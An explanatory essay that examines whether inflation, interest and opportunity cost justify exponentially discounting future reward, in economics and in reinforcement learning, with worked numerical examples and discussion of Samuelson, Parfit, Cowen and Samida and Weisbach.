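# The economic case for exponentially discounting future reward, and where it is weak

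## What exponential discounting is, and the claim made for it

Exponential discounting is a rule for comparing rewards that arrive at different times. It multiplies each reward by a discount factor, a fixed number between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay, and then adds up the results. Economists use the rule to model saving and to weigh public projects whose costs and benefits fall in different years. Computer scientists use it in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward.

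People who defend discounting often point to money. Because of inflation, a dollar next year buys less than a dollar today. A dollar today can also earn interest in the meantime, and people who expect to be richer later will have less need of one more dollar then. These points are roughly true of dollars, but it is much less obvious that they are reasons to discount other things, such as a person's wellbeing or the points a program collects.

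### The discounted sum

Write γ (gamma) for the discount factor and r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the rewards of successive periods, beginning with the present one. The discounted sum is

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 1 now, 0.99 after one period, 0.98 after two and about 0.37 after a hundred. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent introduction to the field, describes an agent with γ near zero as short-sighted. Later rewards count for more as γ approaches one.

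The rule is called "exponential" because the delay is in the exponent, so each extra period reduces the reward's weight by the same proportion, however distant the reward already is. Under this rule, someone who finds €1,000 today and €1,100 in a year equally good must also find €1,000 in five years and €1,100 in six equally good (Fievet, 2021, *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*). The hyperbolic rule, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) uses as a contrast, lacks this property. It gives a reward t periods away the weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the first period of delay halves the weight, while the tenth reduces it by only about 9%.

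Now suppose that an agent receives a reward of 1 in every period, for ever. Call the discounted sum S:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so the sum S satisfies S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *Decision Processes*, uses this derivation to show that the entire future can never be worth more than 1/(1 − γ) times the largest single reward. At γ = 0.99, the endless stream of ones has a present value of 100, meaning that 100 today is worth as much as the whole stream. Without discounting, the total would be infinite, and totals could not be used to rank such streams. The textbook points out that endless $1 payments and endless $100 payments would have the same total.

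Three other numbers express the same steepness as γ. The discount rate, written as a percentage, is d = (1 − γ)/γ. The half-life, the delay at which a reward's weight falls to one half, is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). The effective horizon, the number of periods over which a discounting agent in effect plans, is 1/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate per period | Half-life in periods | Effective horizon in periods |
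|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 13.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 693 | 1,000 |

Writers disagree about which of the last two columns to call the "effective horizon". Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the term for the half-life and calls 1/(1 − γ) the quasi-horizon; from here on, effective horizon means 1/(1 − γ). Rewards beyond either horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 69 periods of a constant stream carry half of its total value, the first 100 about 63%, and the first 300 or so 95%. In practice, though, discounting comes close to limiting how far ahead an agent looks. Hutter remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead, and this window moves forward with the agent without getting longer.

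All of these figures are per period, and a period can be any length of time. If the period is a year, γ = 0.99 resembles a modest interest rate of 1%. If it is a day, a reward a year away keeps less than 3% of its weight. If it is a second, rewards lose half their weight in a little over a minute. Justifying a discount factor by an economic rate therefore requires converting the rate to the same period. An interest rate of 5% a year, converted to steps of one second, gives a factor that differs from 1 only in the ninth decimal place.

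### A banknote, a meal and the enjoyment of the meal

The formula works for any quantity substituted for r, such as a €20 note, the restaurant meal it buys, or the diner's enjoyment of the meal. Arguments about discounting go wrong most easily when they take a reason that applies to one of these quantities and use it for another.

A €20 note is nominal money, an amount in units of currency. If a restaurant raises the price of a meal from €20 to €25 by next year, the note will then buy only four fifths of a meal. That is a good reason to count next year's €20 for less than this year's, but it applies only to amounts of currency. A voucher for one meal would still buy one meal, and a person who keeps accounts in meals has no price rise to correct for.

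A meal is an example of consumption, the goods and services a person uses, which economists measure in real (inflation-adjusted) money. There can be reasons to discount future meals too. A student who rarely eats out may get a lot from a restaurant dinner. If they are well off ten years later and eat out four times a week, one more dinner adds little. So a dinner now may be worth more to them than an identical dinner in ten years.

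Enjoyment stands in here for utility, meaning how good an outcome is for someone, as distinct from the money or goods that produce it. The argument doesn't depend on enjoyment being all that matters. The student who became rich gets less enjoyment from the later dinner, and a person who counts enjoyment directly has already counted that difference. Discounting the later enjoyment for the same reason would count the difference twice. If the two dinners bring exactly the same enjoyment, one tonight and one in ten years, a reason to prefer tonight's would have to be of another kind, perhaps that the later dinner might never happen, or that later enjoyment simply matters less.

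That leaves reward, the number that designers build an artificial agent to accumulate. Reward can stand for any of the other three. If a program manages the restaurant, its designers might reward it for takings in euros, for meals served, or for diners' ratings, a rough proxy for enjoyment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives an example where reward is money. A manager decides each period whether to keep or replace a bus engine, and the reward is operating profit after maintenance. Rawat also warns against equating reward with utility. Designers give the agent its reward function, whereas economists have to infer utility from people's choices.

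Often reward stands for none of the three. In the same textbook that derives 1/(1 − γ), a robot moves around a ten-by-ten grid where one square yields +10 and another −10. These points can't be spent, and nobody enjoys them. In language model training, the reward is often a single score for a correct answer, given when the answer is complete, and a price index has no obvious bearing on such a score. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for this training set γ = 1, which means they do not discount at all.

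### How many motives became one rate

The formula for exponential discounting has mostly psychological origins. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) begins its history in 1834 with the Scottish economist John Rae, who wanted to know why some nations save more than others. Rae thought that the wish to provide for others after one's death and the habit of self-restraint encourage saving, while the uncertainty of life and the pull of immediate pleasures discourage it. He thought, for example, that sailors and soldiers spent freely because their lives were dangerous.

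Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk added in 1889 that people systematically underestimate their future wants, because they imagine them poorly or do not try to. He also began to treat choice over time as an ordinary problem of allocation, like dividing a budget between housing and food. In 1930 the American economist Irving Fisher turned this into a diagram, with this year's consumption on one axis and next year's on the other. A person's willingness to give up consumption next year for consumption now depends partly on how much they expect to have in each year and partly on any preference for the present itself. The diagram helps separate the two, which matters a good deal for the economic case. The preference appears alone only at the points where consumption in the two years is equal.

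In 1937 Paul Samuelson replaced the whole list with a single number. According to Fievet's reconstruction, his five-page article used choices over time to measure utility, and discounting was not its main subject. Samuelson imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a period and earns interest on whatever remains. If the person maximises a discounted sum of utility, an observer can infer the utility function from the pattern of spending.

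Two of Samuelson's assumptions bear on the economic defence of discounting. He assumed that all prices stay constant, so the founding model has no inflation, and he kept the discount rate separate from the interest rate. The discount rate, which he wrote as π, applies to utility. The interest rate r applies to the person's budget and determines how much later spending a given sum can pay for. On the best plan, the utility of a little extra spending at time t is proportional to e^((π − r)t). When r is higher than π, this quantity shrinks over time. If extra spending matters less to someone who already spends more, the person therefore spends more later. When the two rates are equal, spending stays level, and Samuelson suggested that an experimenter could find π by looking for the interest rate at which this happens. The experiment would make no sense if the two rates were the same by definition.

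Samuelson made only modest claims for the model. He kept the discount rate constant "for simplicity" and "in the first instance", and Fievet observes that the later revision this implies never comes. Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a sum of this form. He also denied any link between utility in his sense and "any welfare concept", so he did not intend the model to show how much anyone's future wellbeing should count.

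Economists adopted it anyway, both as a description of behaviour and as a standard for public policy. An axiomatic derivation by Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 added to its standing, but Frederick and colleagues attribute its adoption largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to the formula for compound interest, not to any research showing that it was correct. A euro that earns interest at rate d grows to (1 + d)ᵗ euros after t years, and a person who discounts at rate d divides the utility of something t years away by the same (1 + d)ᵗ. Because the expression is the same, it is easy to forget that one use describes a bank balance and the other a weight on somebody's utility.

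### The claim in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adopted the formula's constant discount rate for practical reasons, according to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Part of the motivation is that a discounted sum stays finite and is easier to compute with. But authors who explain what γ means often use economic arguments.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, list what γ may represent when discounting is part of the problem itself. It may represent the possibility that the agent will be shut down or break at any moment, or the "time value" of rewards. Under time value they include human impatience, the risk that a business fails, inflation, and a positive interest rate equal to (1 − γ)/γ. If γ = 0.99, that rate is 1.01% per period.

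Much of Dewanto and Gallagher's paper concerns the trouble that γ causes in tasks without impatience, inflation or interest, so they are not advocating discounting. But their list of economic reasons for it combines different things. Impatience concerns a person's preferences, inflation concerns currency, and interest concerns what an investor can do with currency, yet they give all of these as grounds for shrinking the same quantity, a unit of reward. They cite Samuelson's 1937 article for the economic motivation, but that article holds prices fixed and keeps interest separate from the discount on utility.

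Not every paper gives the monetary reasons for discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* explains γ by the agent's time preferences, unknown termination times and smaller errors in learning, and leaves out inflation. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* (2023) treats money's loss of value as something that needs a different model. Standard discounting shrinks a reward according to how long the agent waits for it and assumes that the reward keeps its utility once obtained, but money continues to lose value after its owner receives it.

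Each of the economic reasons can hold for money without supporting exponential discounting of reward. To support it, a reason must apply to utility or an artificial agent's reward as well as to money or goods, and it must yield a constant rate. Inflation, for example, does not yield a constant rate if prices rise by 2% in one year and 8% in the next. The discount factors are then 0.98 and 0.93, and no single γ matches both.

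## Inflation: why a fixed sum of money buys less later

Inflation, a general rise in prices, is a good reason to prefer €100 today to €100 in twenty years. If prices rise at a constant percentage rate, the value of the later sum falls exponentially with the delay, as in the discounting formula. But this reason applies only to amounts fixed in currency, and the rewards of artificial agents rarely are.

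### How fast a fixed sum loses purchasing power

Suppose prices rise by 3% every year. A basket of groceries that costs €100 today will cost €103 in a year and €100 × 1.03²⁰ = €180.61 in twenty years. A payment of €100 in twenty years will then buy only about 55% of the basket. Its nominal value is still €100, but its real value, in today's prices, is €55.37. Each year of delay multiplies what the sum will buy by a discount factor of 1/1.03, or about 0.971.

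Inflation is seldom so steady. The real value of a payment is its nominal value divided by (1 + inflation) for each year of delay, using that year's rate. This produces an exponential curve only if the rate is the same every year. In *Does experience with high inflation affect intertemporal decision making?*, Macchia, Plagnol and Reimers (2018) give figures for Britain and Argentina that show how far the rates can differ.

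| Country and year | Inflation | Discount factor for one year | Years until a fixed sum buys half as much, at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2016 | 1.6% | 0.984 | 44 |
| Britain, 2011 | 4.2% | 0.960 | 17 |
| Argentina, 2016 | 40.3% | 0.713 | 2 |

An average of unequal inflation rates gives the right real value at the end of a period but the wrong values along the way. If inflation is 4.2% for five years and then 1.6% for five years, £100 after ten years buys what £75.20 buys at the start. A constant rate of 2.9% gives almost the same value at ten years. At five years, though, the real value is £81.40, while the constant rate gives £86.70. If the low inflation comes first, the real value at five years is £92.40.

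During Zimbabwe's hyperinflation in 2008, prices at times rose by 100% a day, according to Macchia and colleagues. Thirty such days multiply prices by about a billion, so anyone who expected that rate to last should have preferred one Zimbabwean dollar today to 300 million in a month.

Prices can also fall. If they fall by 1% a year, €100 in twenty years will buy what €122 buys today, and the discount factor is 1/0.99, which is greater than 1. Discounting for inflation then means counting later sums for more than earlier ones, and an endless stream of equal payments has infinite value. One of the main practical reasons for discounting in reinforcement learning is to keep the total value finite, and inflation can't guarantee that.

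### Nominal rates, real rates and a common mistake

Banks usually quote a nominal interest rate, the rate at which the number of euros in an account grows. At 5%, €100 becomes €105 in a year. If prices rise by 3% in that year, an item that cost €1 now costs €1.03, so €105 buys 105/1.03 = 101.94 items where €100 used to buy 100. The saver's purchasing power has grown by 1.94%, which is the real interest rate. Economists call the general formula the Fisher relation, after Irving Fisher:

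1 + nominal rate = (1 + real rate) × (1 + inflation)

Many people estimate the real rate by subtracting inflation from the nominal rate, which gives 2% here and is close enough. This shortcut is much less accurate when inflation is high. With Argentina's 40.3% inflation and a nominal rate of 50%, subtraction gives 9.7%, but the correct real rate is 6.9%.

The relation also means that a nominal rate of 5% already includes the 3% that makes up for rising prices, so inflation and nominal interest are not independent reasons to discount. Dewanto and Gallagher's list of reasons for γ contains both inflation and a positive interest rate, and a reader who applied both to the same payment could easily count inflation twice. A fixed €100 due in twenty years is worth €37.70 today at a nominal rate of 5%. Discounting it by another 3% a year for inflation would wrongly reduce that value to €20.90.

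A more common mistake is to discount a real benefit at a nominal rate. Suppose that a town is considering a flood barrier. In twenty years the barrier will prevent damage that would cost €100 million to repair at today's prices. The nominal interest rate is 5% and inflation is 3%. The town's accountants can find the present value in either of two ways:

- They can stay in real terms and discount €100 million at the real rate of 1.94%. The result is 100/1.0194²⁰ = €68.1 million.
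- They can convert everything to nominal terms. The repairs will then cost €180.6 million in the euros of that year, and 180.6/1.05²⁰ is again €68.1 million.

If the accountants instead discount the €100 million at 5%, they get €37.7 million. This is 55.4% of the correct figure, the same percentage as in the grocery example, because they have deducted twenty years of inflation from a benefit that inflation had not reduced. At a cost of €50 million the barrier is worth building, but the town would reject it based on the mistaken figure. The proportional error grows with time. If the damage were fifty years away, the correct value would be €38.2 million and the mistaken one €8.7 million.

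The opposite mistake is to discount a fixed sum at the real rate, which would value a pension paying a fixed €100 in twenty years at €68.10 today instead of €37.70. Both rates are useful, provided that the rate and the amount are either both nominal or both real.

### Why inflation does not shrink utility

Dry houses, like the voucher for one meal, keep their value when prices rise. Inflation changes only the value of the euros in which people state the benefit.

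Inflation reduces what a fixed sum of money will buy later, but it isn't a reason to discount later enjoyment. A woman planning a dinner with friends in ten years might keep one budget in a currency with 2% annual inflation and another in a currency with 40%. Over ten years, a fixed sum keeps 82% of its purchasing power in the first currency and about 3% in the second. Using these figures to discount the friends' enjoyment would give the same evening two different weights, but the choice of currency can't affect how much the evening matters.

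Inflation can make people worse off. It reduces what cash savings can buy, and wages often rise later than prices. Someone who expects to be poorer for these reasons should forecast less future utility. That forecast already includes the loss, so discounting the utility for inflation as well would count the loss twice, as with the student's later dinner.

Even when a person's utility does depend on a fixed sum of money, inflation does not usually reduce their utility at the same rate as it reduces what the money buys. Suppose a pensioner lives entirely on a fixed payment, and their utility is proportional to the square root of what it buys. After twenty years of 3% inflation, the payment buys 55.4% as much but provides 74.4% as much utility, because √0.554 = 0.744. Their utility falls by about 1.5% a year, half the rate at which the money loses value.

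Inflation therefore justifies discounting a reward when its amount is fixed in currency in advance and the person whose interests count values it in proportion to what it will buy. The discount factor for each year is then 1/(1 + inflation in that year), which depends on the calendar year and not on the length of the wait. A constant γ also requires constant inflation. If the amount rises with prices, as an index-linked pension does, or if a nominal interest rate already accounts for inflation, no further discount for inflation is needed.

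Few artificial agents meet this condition, though a program might if it manages fixed payments over many years and earns reward for each euro it collects. The operating profit in Rawat's bus-engine example is also money, but if the modeller assumes that fares and repair bills stay at today's prices, the profits are already in real terms.

Another obstacle is that inflation of 3% a year would justify γ = 0.99 only if each step of the agent's task lasted about four months.

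### Value lost after a reward arrives

In the examples so far, a payment loses value before anyone receives it. *Reinforcement Learning with Depreciating Assets* models the loss that continues after it is received, for instance while money lies in a drawer. In the paper, Taylor Dohmen and Ashutosh Trivedi prove that such losses need not change an agent's best plan.

In their model, an agent keeps every reward it receives, but each reward retains only a fixed fraction q of its value from one period to the next. The agent's score in each period is the total value of everything it holds, and it aims to maximise the discounted sum of these scores, with discount factor γ.

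Consider a reward r that arrives after k periods. It adds r to the score when it arrives, qr one period later, q²r the period after that, and so on. With discounting, its total contribution is

γᵏr + γᵏ⁺¹qr + γᵏ⁺²q²r + … = γᵏr × (1 + γq + (γq)² + …) = γᵏr / (1 − γq)

Here γᵏr is what the reward would contribute to an ordinary discounted sum. The multiplier 1/(1 − γq) contains neither r nor k, so it is the same for every reward, large or small, early or late. Adding up all the rewards gives

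total value with depreciation = ordinary discounted value / (1 − γq)

Regrouping this infinite sum is valid because the rewards are bounded and both γ and q are below 1. Multiplying every plan's value by the same positive number doesn't change how the plans rank, so whichever plan was best without depreciation is still best with it.

Dohmen and Trivedi illustrate the model with an employee who buys used cars for a dealership. A simplified version, in which the employee buys a single car, shows how depreciation differs from discounting. In one market, the employee has a one-in-two chance each day of finding a car worth 5. In the other, the chance is one in four and the car is worth 7. With γ = 0.5 per day, the expected discounted value is 3.33 in the first market and 2.80 in the second, so the employee should go to the first. With γ = 0.9, the values are 4.55 and 5.38, so the second market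 is better.

If the car loses 20% of its value every day after purchase, then q = 0.8. With γ = 0.5, both values are multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67, and the first market is still better. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57, and the second market is still better. The employee's best choice of market therefore depends on γ but not on q, which only affects how much the trip is worth.

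Every reward declines in the same way after it arrives, and because the future is endless, an early reward has no more time to lose value than a late one. When q = 0, a reward counts only in the period when it arrives, and the formula reduces to the ordinary discounted sum. When q = 1, a reward keeps its full value for ever, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − γ). Dohmen and Trivedi prove a similar result for an agent that maximises its long-run average score instead of a discounted sum. The multiplier is then 1/(1 − q), and the best plan again stays the same.

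The model suits things that lose value as they age, such as used cars, better than it suits money. Suppose inflation is 3%, so we set q = 1/1.03, and the agent receives a reward of 100 today and another in twenty years. When the later reward arrives, it is worth 100 under the model, while the older one is worth 55.4. But two €100 notes buy the same amount on any given day, whatever their age. In twenty years, both will buy what €55.40 buys today.

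To apply the model to fixed payments, one must first convert each payment into what it will buy on the day it arrives. This ordinary correction for inflation can change the best plan because it shrinks later payments more than earlier ones. The theorem covers only the value that money loses after it arrives, while the agent holds it. That loss doesn't affect the plan, so it gives the agent no additional reason to prefer earlier rewards.

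The theorem has limits. If the task ends on a known date, the multiplier is not the same for all rewards, because a late reward has fewer periods in which to count. The multiplier also varies if some assets last longer than others. With γ = 0.9, a reward that keeps 95% of its value each period counts for nearly four times as much as an equal reward that keeps only half, so an agent choosing between them should take this into account. Dohmen and Trivedi leave open what happens when the depreciation rate depends on the agent's situation.

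### Inflation in experiments on impatience

A different argument for discounting is based on how people behave. In many experiments, people choose a smaller sum now over a larger one later, and researchers calculate a discount rate from their choices. If the participants expect inflation, part of that rate may reflect rising prices rather than impatience. Someone who has no preference for the present but expects prices to rise by 20% will ask for €120 next year in place of €100 today, and the researcher will record a discount rate of 20%.

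Frederick and colleagues explain that the usual method of estimating discount rates assumes $100 provides as much utility in five years as it does now. Inflation makes this false and biases the estimates upwards, by an amount that depends on participants' experience and expectations of inflation. They cite a 1989 study in which Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil asked people who had lived with three-digit inflation how much money they would want later in place of a sum due immediately. The delays ranged from six months to four years, and the resulting discount rates ranged from 9% to 60% a year.

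Frederick and colleagues think that inflation and other confounds, such as doubt about being paid and expecting to become richer, might entirely explain these answers. Inflation alone probably doesn't explain them. To compensate fully for three-digit inflation, participants would have needed a rate of at least 100%, so they either expected much less inflation in future or corrected for only part of it.

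We can estimate the size of inflation's effect in another example. Warner and Pleeter studied more than 60,000 members of the US military choosing between a lump sum and yearly payments. A person in one typical position could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The two options were generally equal in value at a discount rate of 17.5%, yet over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum.

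The yearly payments did not rise with prices, and inflation had averaged 4.2% over the previous four years. If the personnel expected inflation to continue at that rate, the 17.5% corresponds to a real rate of 12.8% under the Fisher relation. Inflation then explains nearly five percentage points, but most of the apparent impatience remains.

Macchia and colleagues tested the effect directly by telling participants what inflation would be. They asked 219 people in Argentina and 174 in Britain to imagine inheriting a safe investment in an unnamed country where inflation was either 2% or 20%. Participants chose between 10,000 units of a fictitious currency after a delay and smaller amounts immediately. With a five-year delay, a perfectly patient person who corrected for inflation would accept about 9,060 units now at 2% inflation and about 4,020 at 20%.

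People discounted more steeply when the stated inflation rate was 20% than when it was 2%. Argentines discounted more steeply than Britons at both rates, but the higher rate did not increase their discounting by more than it did Britons'. Experience of inflation thus seems to go with steeper discounting in general, but not with a stronger response to the stated rate. The researchers had excluded 99 participants who failed questions about the scenario, including one on the inflation rate. When they put these people back, the effect of inflation was no longer statistically significant. The effect should be weaker among people who had not taken in the rate, but this result suggests that researchers can't assume participants have inflation in mind.

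Macchia and colleagues also describe earlier experiments comparing different kinds of reward. Ostaszewski, Green and Myerson found that Polish participants valued a delayed reward more highly when it was in US dollars than when it was in old zlotys, a currency with high inflation. Takahashi and colleagues found that Thai participants, during a period of economic turbulence, discounted money more steeply than rice, whereas people usually discount food more steeply than money. If people were equally impatient for all rewards, neither difference should have appeared. Both differences could arise if people were partly correcting for a currency's falling value, although participants may also have trusted the dollar more for other reasons or felt uncertain about money.

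*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) has the largest set of results, with answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries. Participants first chose between about 10% of average monthly household income now and 110% of that sum in a year ($500 or $550 in the United States). If they took the money now, the later offer rose to 120%, and then to 150%. The researchers also asked about payments participants would have to make, and combined the answers into a score from 0 to 19, where 19 meant always taking gains immediately and putting off payments. Average scores ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina.

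The link with inflation was modest at ordinary rates and much stronger at very high ones. Some of this pattern follows from the study's design. At Argentina's 2016 inflation rate of 40.3%, the 110% and 120% offers would both buy less in a year than the original sum buys now, so a perfectly patient person should refuse them. Where inflation is above 50%, such a person should refuse even the 150% offer, so the questions about gains cannot distinguish patient people from impatient ones.

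Ruggeri and colleagues found that people in countries with hyperinflation discounted very steeply when receiving money but not when paying it. This does not fit a simple correction for inflation. Rising prices make a fixed payment easier to bear later, so people who expect high inflation should also want to delay paying. Perhaps they doubted that a promised gain would arrive, or did not work through what inflation does to a debt. All the choices were hypothetical, so participants had no financial reason to answer carefully.

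Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret. According to Macchia and colleagues, Wang, Rieger and Hens ran a discounting task in 53 countries and found no association between discounting and either current inflation or its recent maximum. Causation may also run the other way. A government can raise employment for a while by creating unexpected inflation, but this leads to higher inflation later, and a more patient country might avoid doing it. In data from up to 88 economies between 1961 and 2009, Hübner and Vannoorenberghe found that more patient countries had lower average inflation. Because past inflation could have made people impatient, they used differences in how languages express future time as an indirect indicator of patience.

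Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems. Krupka and Stephens (2013), in *The stability of measured time preferences*, used repeated surveys of the same households from the mid-1970s and found that measured discount rates moved with inflation and household income. According to the summary in Meier and Sprenger's *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, the rates rose while inflation was rising substantially.

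Meier and Sprenger found that discount rates were stable among about 1,400 people at a tax assistance centre in Boston in 2007 and 2008. Participants chose between $50 later and a smaller sum, from $14 to $49, sooner, and one in ten were paid according to one of their choices. But the test was not well suited to detecting an effect of inflation. Most of the 2008 participants had not taken part in 2007, and the delays were one month or six months. Even at 4% inflation, a month's delay reduces the purchasing power of $50 by about 16 cents, while the least anyone could give up by taking the money sooner was $1.

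Krupka and Stephens conclude that such surveys measure the interest rate a household faces more than its impatience, and inflation affects that rate. Cohen, Ericson and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Time Preferences*, reach a related conclusion about experiments with dated payments, the method used in more than 60% of the 222 publications they surveyed. These experiments directly measure the return people require on money. To treat that return as a discount rate on utility, researchers have to assume that participants consume each payment as soon as they receive it, although most people can save or borrow. A household that can earn 10% at a bank has reason to ask for €110 next year instead of €100 today, however patient it is.

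## Interest: why money received early can become more

A deposit that earns 2% a year after inflation grows from €1,000 to about €2,690 in fifty years. Someone who receives €1,000 today can therefore have more in fifty years than someone who receives €1,000 then. Interest, unlike inflation, is a reason to prefer early money even when prices never change. But it applies only if the recipient can invest what they receive, and many of the benefits governments weigh cannot be invested.

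### Present value and opportunity cost

Present value is the same calculation in reverse. At a real return of d, an amount X due in t years is worth X/(1 + d)ᵗ today, so €2,690 in fifty years is worth €1,000 at 2%.

Suppose a town can spend €1,000 today on a project that will yield €2,000 in fifty years, at today's prices. If the town deposited the €1,000 instead, it would have about €2,690 by then. Economists call the value of this lost alternative the opportunity cost of the project. The project wastes money because the town could use the deposit to make either its future or its present residents better off. It could deposit the full €1,000 and leave its future residents with about €690 more than the project would. Or it could deposit €743, which would also grow to €2,000, and spend the other €257 on its present residents.

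This argument doesn't depend on impatience. A council that cared equally about today's residents and those living in fifty years would still reject the project. The council could also skip discounting and compare what the project and the deposit would each be worth in fifty years. Samida and Weisbach point out in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting* (2007) that the two methods are algebraically equivalent, in reply to writers who accept opportunity costs but reject discounting. An artificial agent has the same reason to want early reward only if its environment lets it invest what it earns.

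### Benefits that nobody can reinvest

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that early money can be worth more, but he denied that this justifies discounting everything. In *Energy policy and the further future* (1983), he argued that the case from opportunity cost fails for benefits such as health and the quality of the environment. He returned to the subject in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and, with the economist Tyler Cowen, in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992).

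One of the examples is a landscape that would be lost to an airport. If the airport goes ahead, people will lose the enjoyment of the countryside this year and every year after. Walkers who enjoy the valley this year can't put their enjoyment in a bank and take out 2.69 times as much in fifty years, because they consume it on the day. So the fact that money grows is no reason to count the enjoyment lost in year fifty for less than the enjoyment lost in year one.

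Samida and Weisbach reply that enjoyment has an equivalent in money. If a walker would need €100 to give up the valley in ten years' time, they would accept €82 today for agreeing to do so, because they could invest it at 2% a year and have €100 by then. This is correct about the payment, but it doesn't show that walks in ten years matter 18% less than walks now, because the walker still needs the full €100 when the loss occurs.

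The monetary value of the walks may also change. Samida and Weisbach discuss the philosopher John Broome's observation that most goods become cheaper as production improves but open countryside does not. Suppose a year of walks is worth €100 today and its value rises by 2% a year relative to other goods. In fifty years it will be worth €269, which discounted at 2% is €100 again. If the value rises by more than 2% a year, the later walks count for more than the present ones.

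Samida and Weisbach accept all this and say it is consistent with discounting, provided that analysts use the right future prices. But then the result depends mostly on a forecast of how scarce countryside will become. An analyst who leaves the price at €100 and discounts at 2% will value the walks in year fifty at €37, which is right only if their real price never changes. Samida and Weisbach also doubt that anyone can predict the price. They note that American farmland has shrunk by almost 360,000 square miles since 1950, while urban areas have grown by only about 69,000 since 1945, so the amount of land that is neither farmed nor urban has increased. But people may not want to walk on abandoned farmland.

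Parfit's second example is a pollutant that will cause congenital deformities. Suppose that €100,000 would fully compensate an injured person, whenever the injury happens. A government would need the whole sum now for an injury today, but for an injury in fifty years it could set aside €37,150 now and let it grow. The later injury costs less to compensate, but it is just as bad for the person who suffers it.

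This difference matters when a government chooses between policies. One way of disposing of waste might injure 100 people this year, and another might injure 200 people in fifty years. The present cost of compensation is €10 million for the first and about €7.4 million for the second, so a discounted comparison favours the second. That choice is defensible if the government sets up the fund and the money makes up for the injuries. Without the fund, the lower cost of compensation is irrelevant, and the government has chosen to injure twice as many people.

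Samida and Weisbach answer that compensation is feasible for large projects within one country, and that treatment will probably become cheaper. Cheaper treatment would be a good reason to expect a smaller loss, but the fact that compensation is feasible doesn't help the injured unless somebody pays it.

### The circularity argument

Cowen and Parfit had a further objection, which applies even to money. People who defend discounting often take the rate from the return on capital, meaning what an extra investment in machines, buildings and so on will earn. According to Cowen and Parfit, this return depends on other choices that a society makes, above all on how much it saves. The argument can be laid out in four steps:

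1. Investors take the best opportunities first, so the more capital a society already has, the less an extra unit earns.
2. The amount of capital depends on how much the society saves.
3. How much it saves depends on how steeply it discounts the future.
4. The return on capital is therefore partly a result of discounting, and can't serve as an independent justification for it.

A textbook growth model shows how much a society's saving could affect its return on capital. Suppose that owners of capital receive a third of all income, that 5% of capital wears out each year, and that population and technology stay the same. If the society saves 20% of its income, the return on capital eventually settles at 3.3%. If it saves 25%, the return settles at 1.7%, and if it saves a third, the return falls to zero. People in this model end up saving 20% if they discount utility at 3.3% a year, and a third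 if they don't discount it at all. So an economist who recommends discounting utility at 3.3% because the first society's return is 3.3% has only measured that society's impatience.

The first step assumes diminishing returns, and opportunity cost disappears only if the return falls to zero, which it might not. If new inventions always provide more ways to earn 2%, a society that does not discount utility can save as much as it likes and €1,000 will still grow to €2,690 in fifty years. Technology then determines the return, and a project that turns the same €1,000 into only €2,000 over that time is still a waste.

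Samida and Weisbach have a different answer, which works even if returns diminish. They compare projects while holding fixed how wealth is divided between generations, an approach they take from Louis Kaplow's *Discounting Dollars, Discounting Lives* (2006). The choice of project then has no direct effect on the return, so a town choosing between a flood barrier and a deposit can take the 2% as given, whatever mixture of impatience and technology produced it.

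This seems right for choosing between two ways of saving the same amount. It doesn't answer Cowen and Parfit on how much a society ought to save for its descendants, where the return depends on how much it saves.

### The Paretian reply

Samida and Weisbach's main argument uses the Pareto principle, which favours any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. They apply it to whole generations, so some individuals within a generation may still lose.

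Suppose a government can spend $1 million now to produce benefits worth $100 million in a hundred years. If it invested the $1 million at 5% instead, it would have $131.5 million by then. It could therefore give future people $31.5 million more at the same cost, or give them the same $100 million by investing about $760,000. Either option leaves one generation better off and the other no worse off, so the project is a poor way to help future people. The project would be better than investing only if the return were below about 4.7%.

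This argument gives future people the same weight as people today. Samida and Weisbach, who assume that a unit of wellbeing counts equally whenever it occurs, illustrate this with an example adapted from the legal scholar Richard Revesz. Two generations, fifty years apart, share 100 units of resources, and investments return 3% a year. If each generation is allotted 50 units, the second generation's share grows to about 220 before it is born, so it can consume more than four times as much as the first. For the two generations to consume equally, the first should take about 81 units and invest the other 19, which will grow to about 81.

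The argument is vulnerable because the first generation could take its 81 units and then spend the 19 as well, leaving the second with nothing.

### Whether anyone would invest the money and pass it on

Samida and Weisbach acknowledge that without an actual transfer, passing a discounted cost-benefit test shows only that the winners could compensate the losers and still gain. But they think such transfers are available. Suppose a project gives the present generation $100 and costs a later one $90, and the present generation already plans to leave a legacy of $1,000. That generation can carry out the project and add between $90 and $100 to the legacy, so both generations gain. Each generation leaves the next an enormous amount, and governments can also adjust taxes and public debt.

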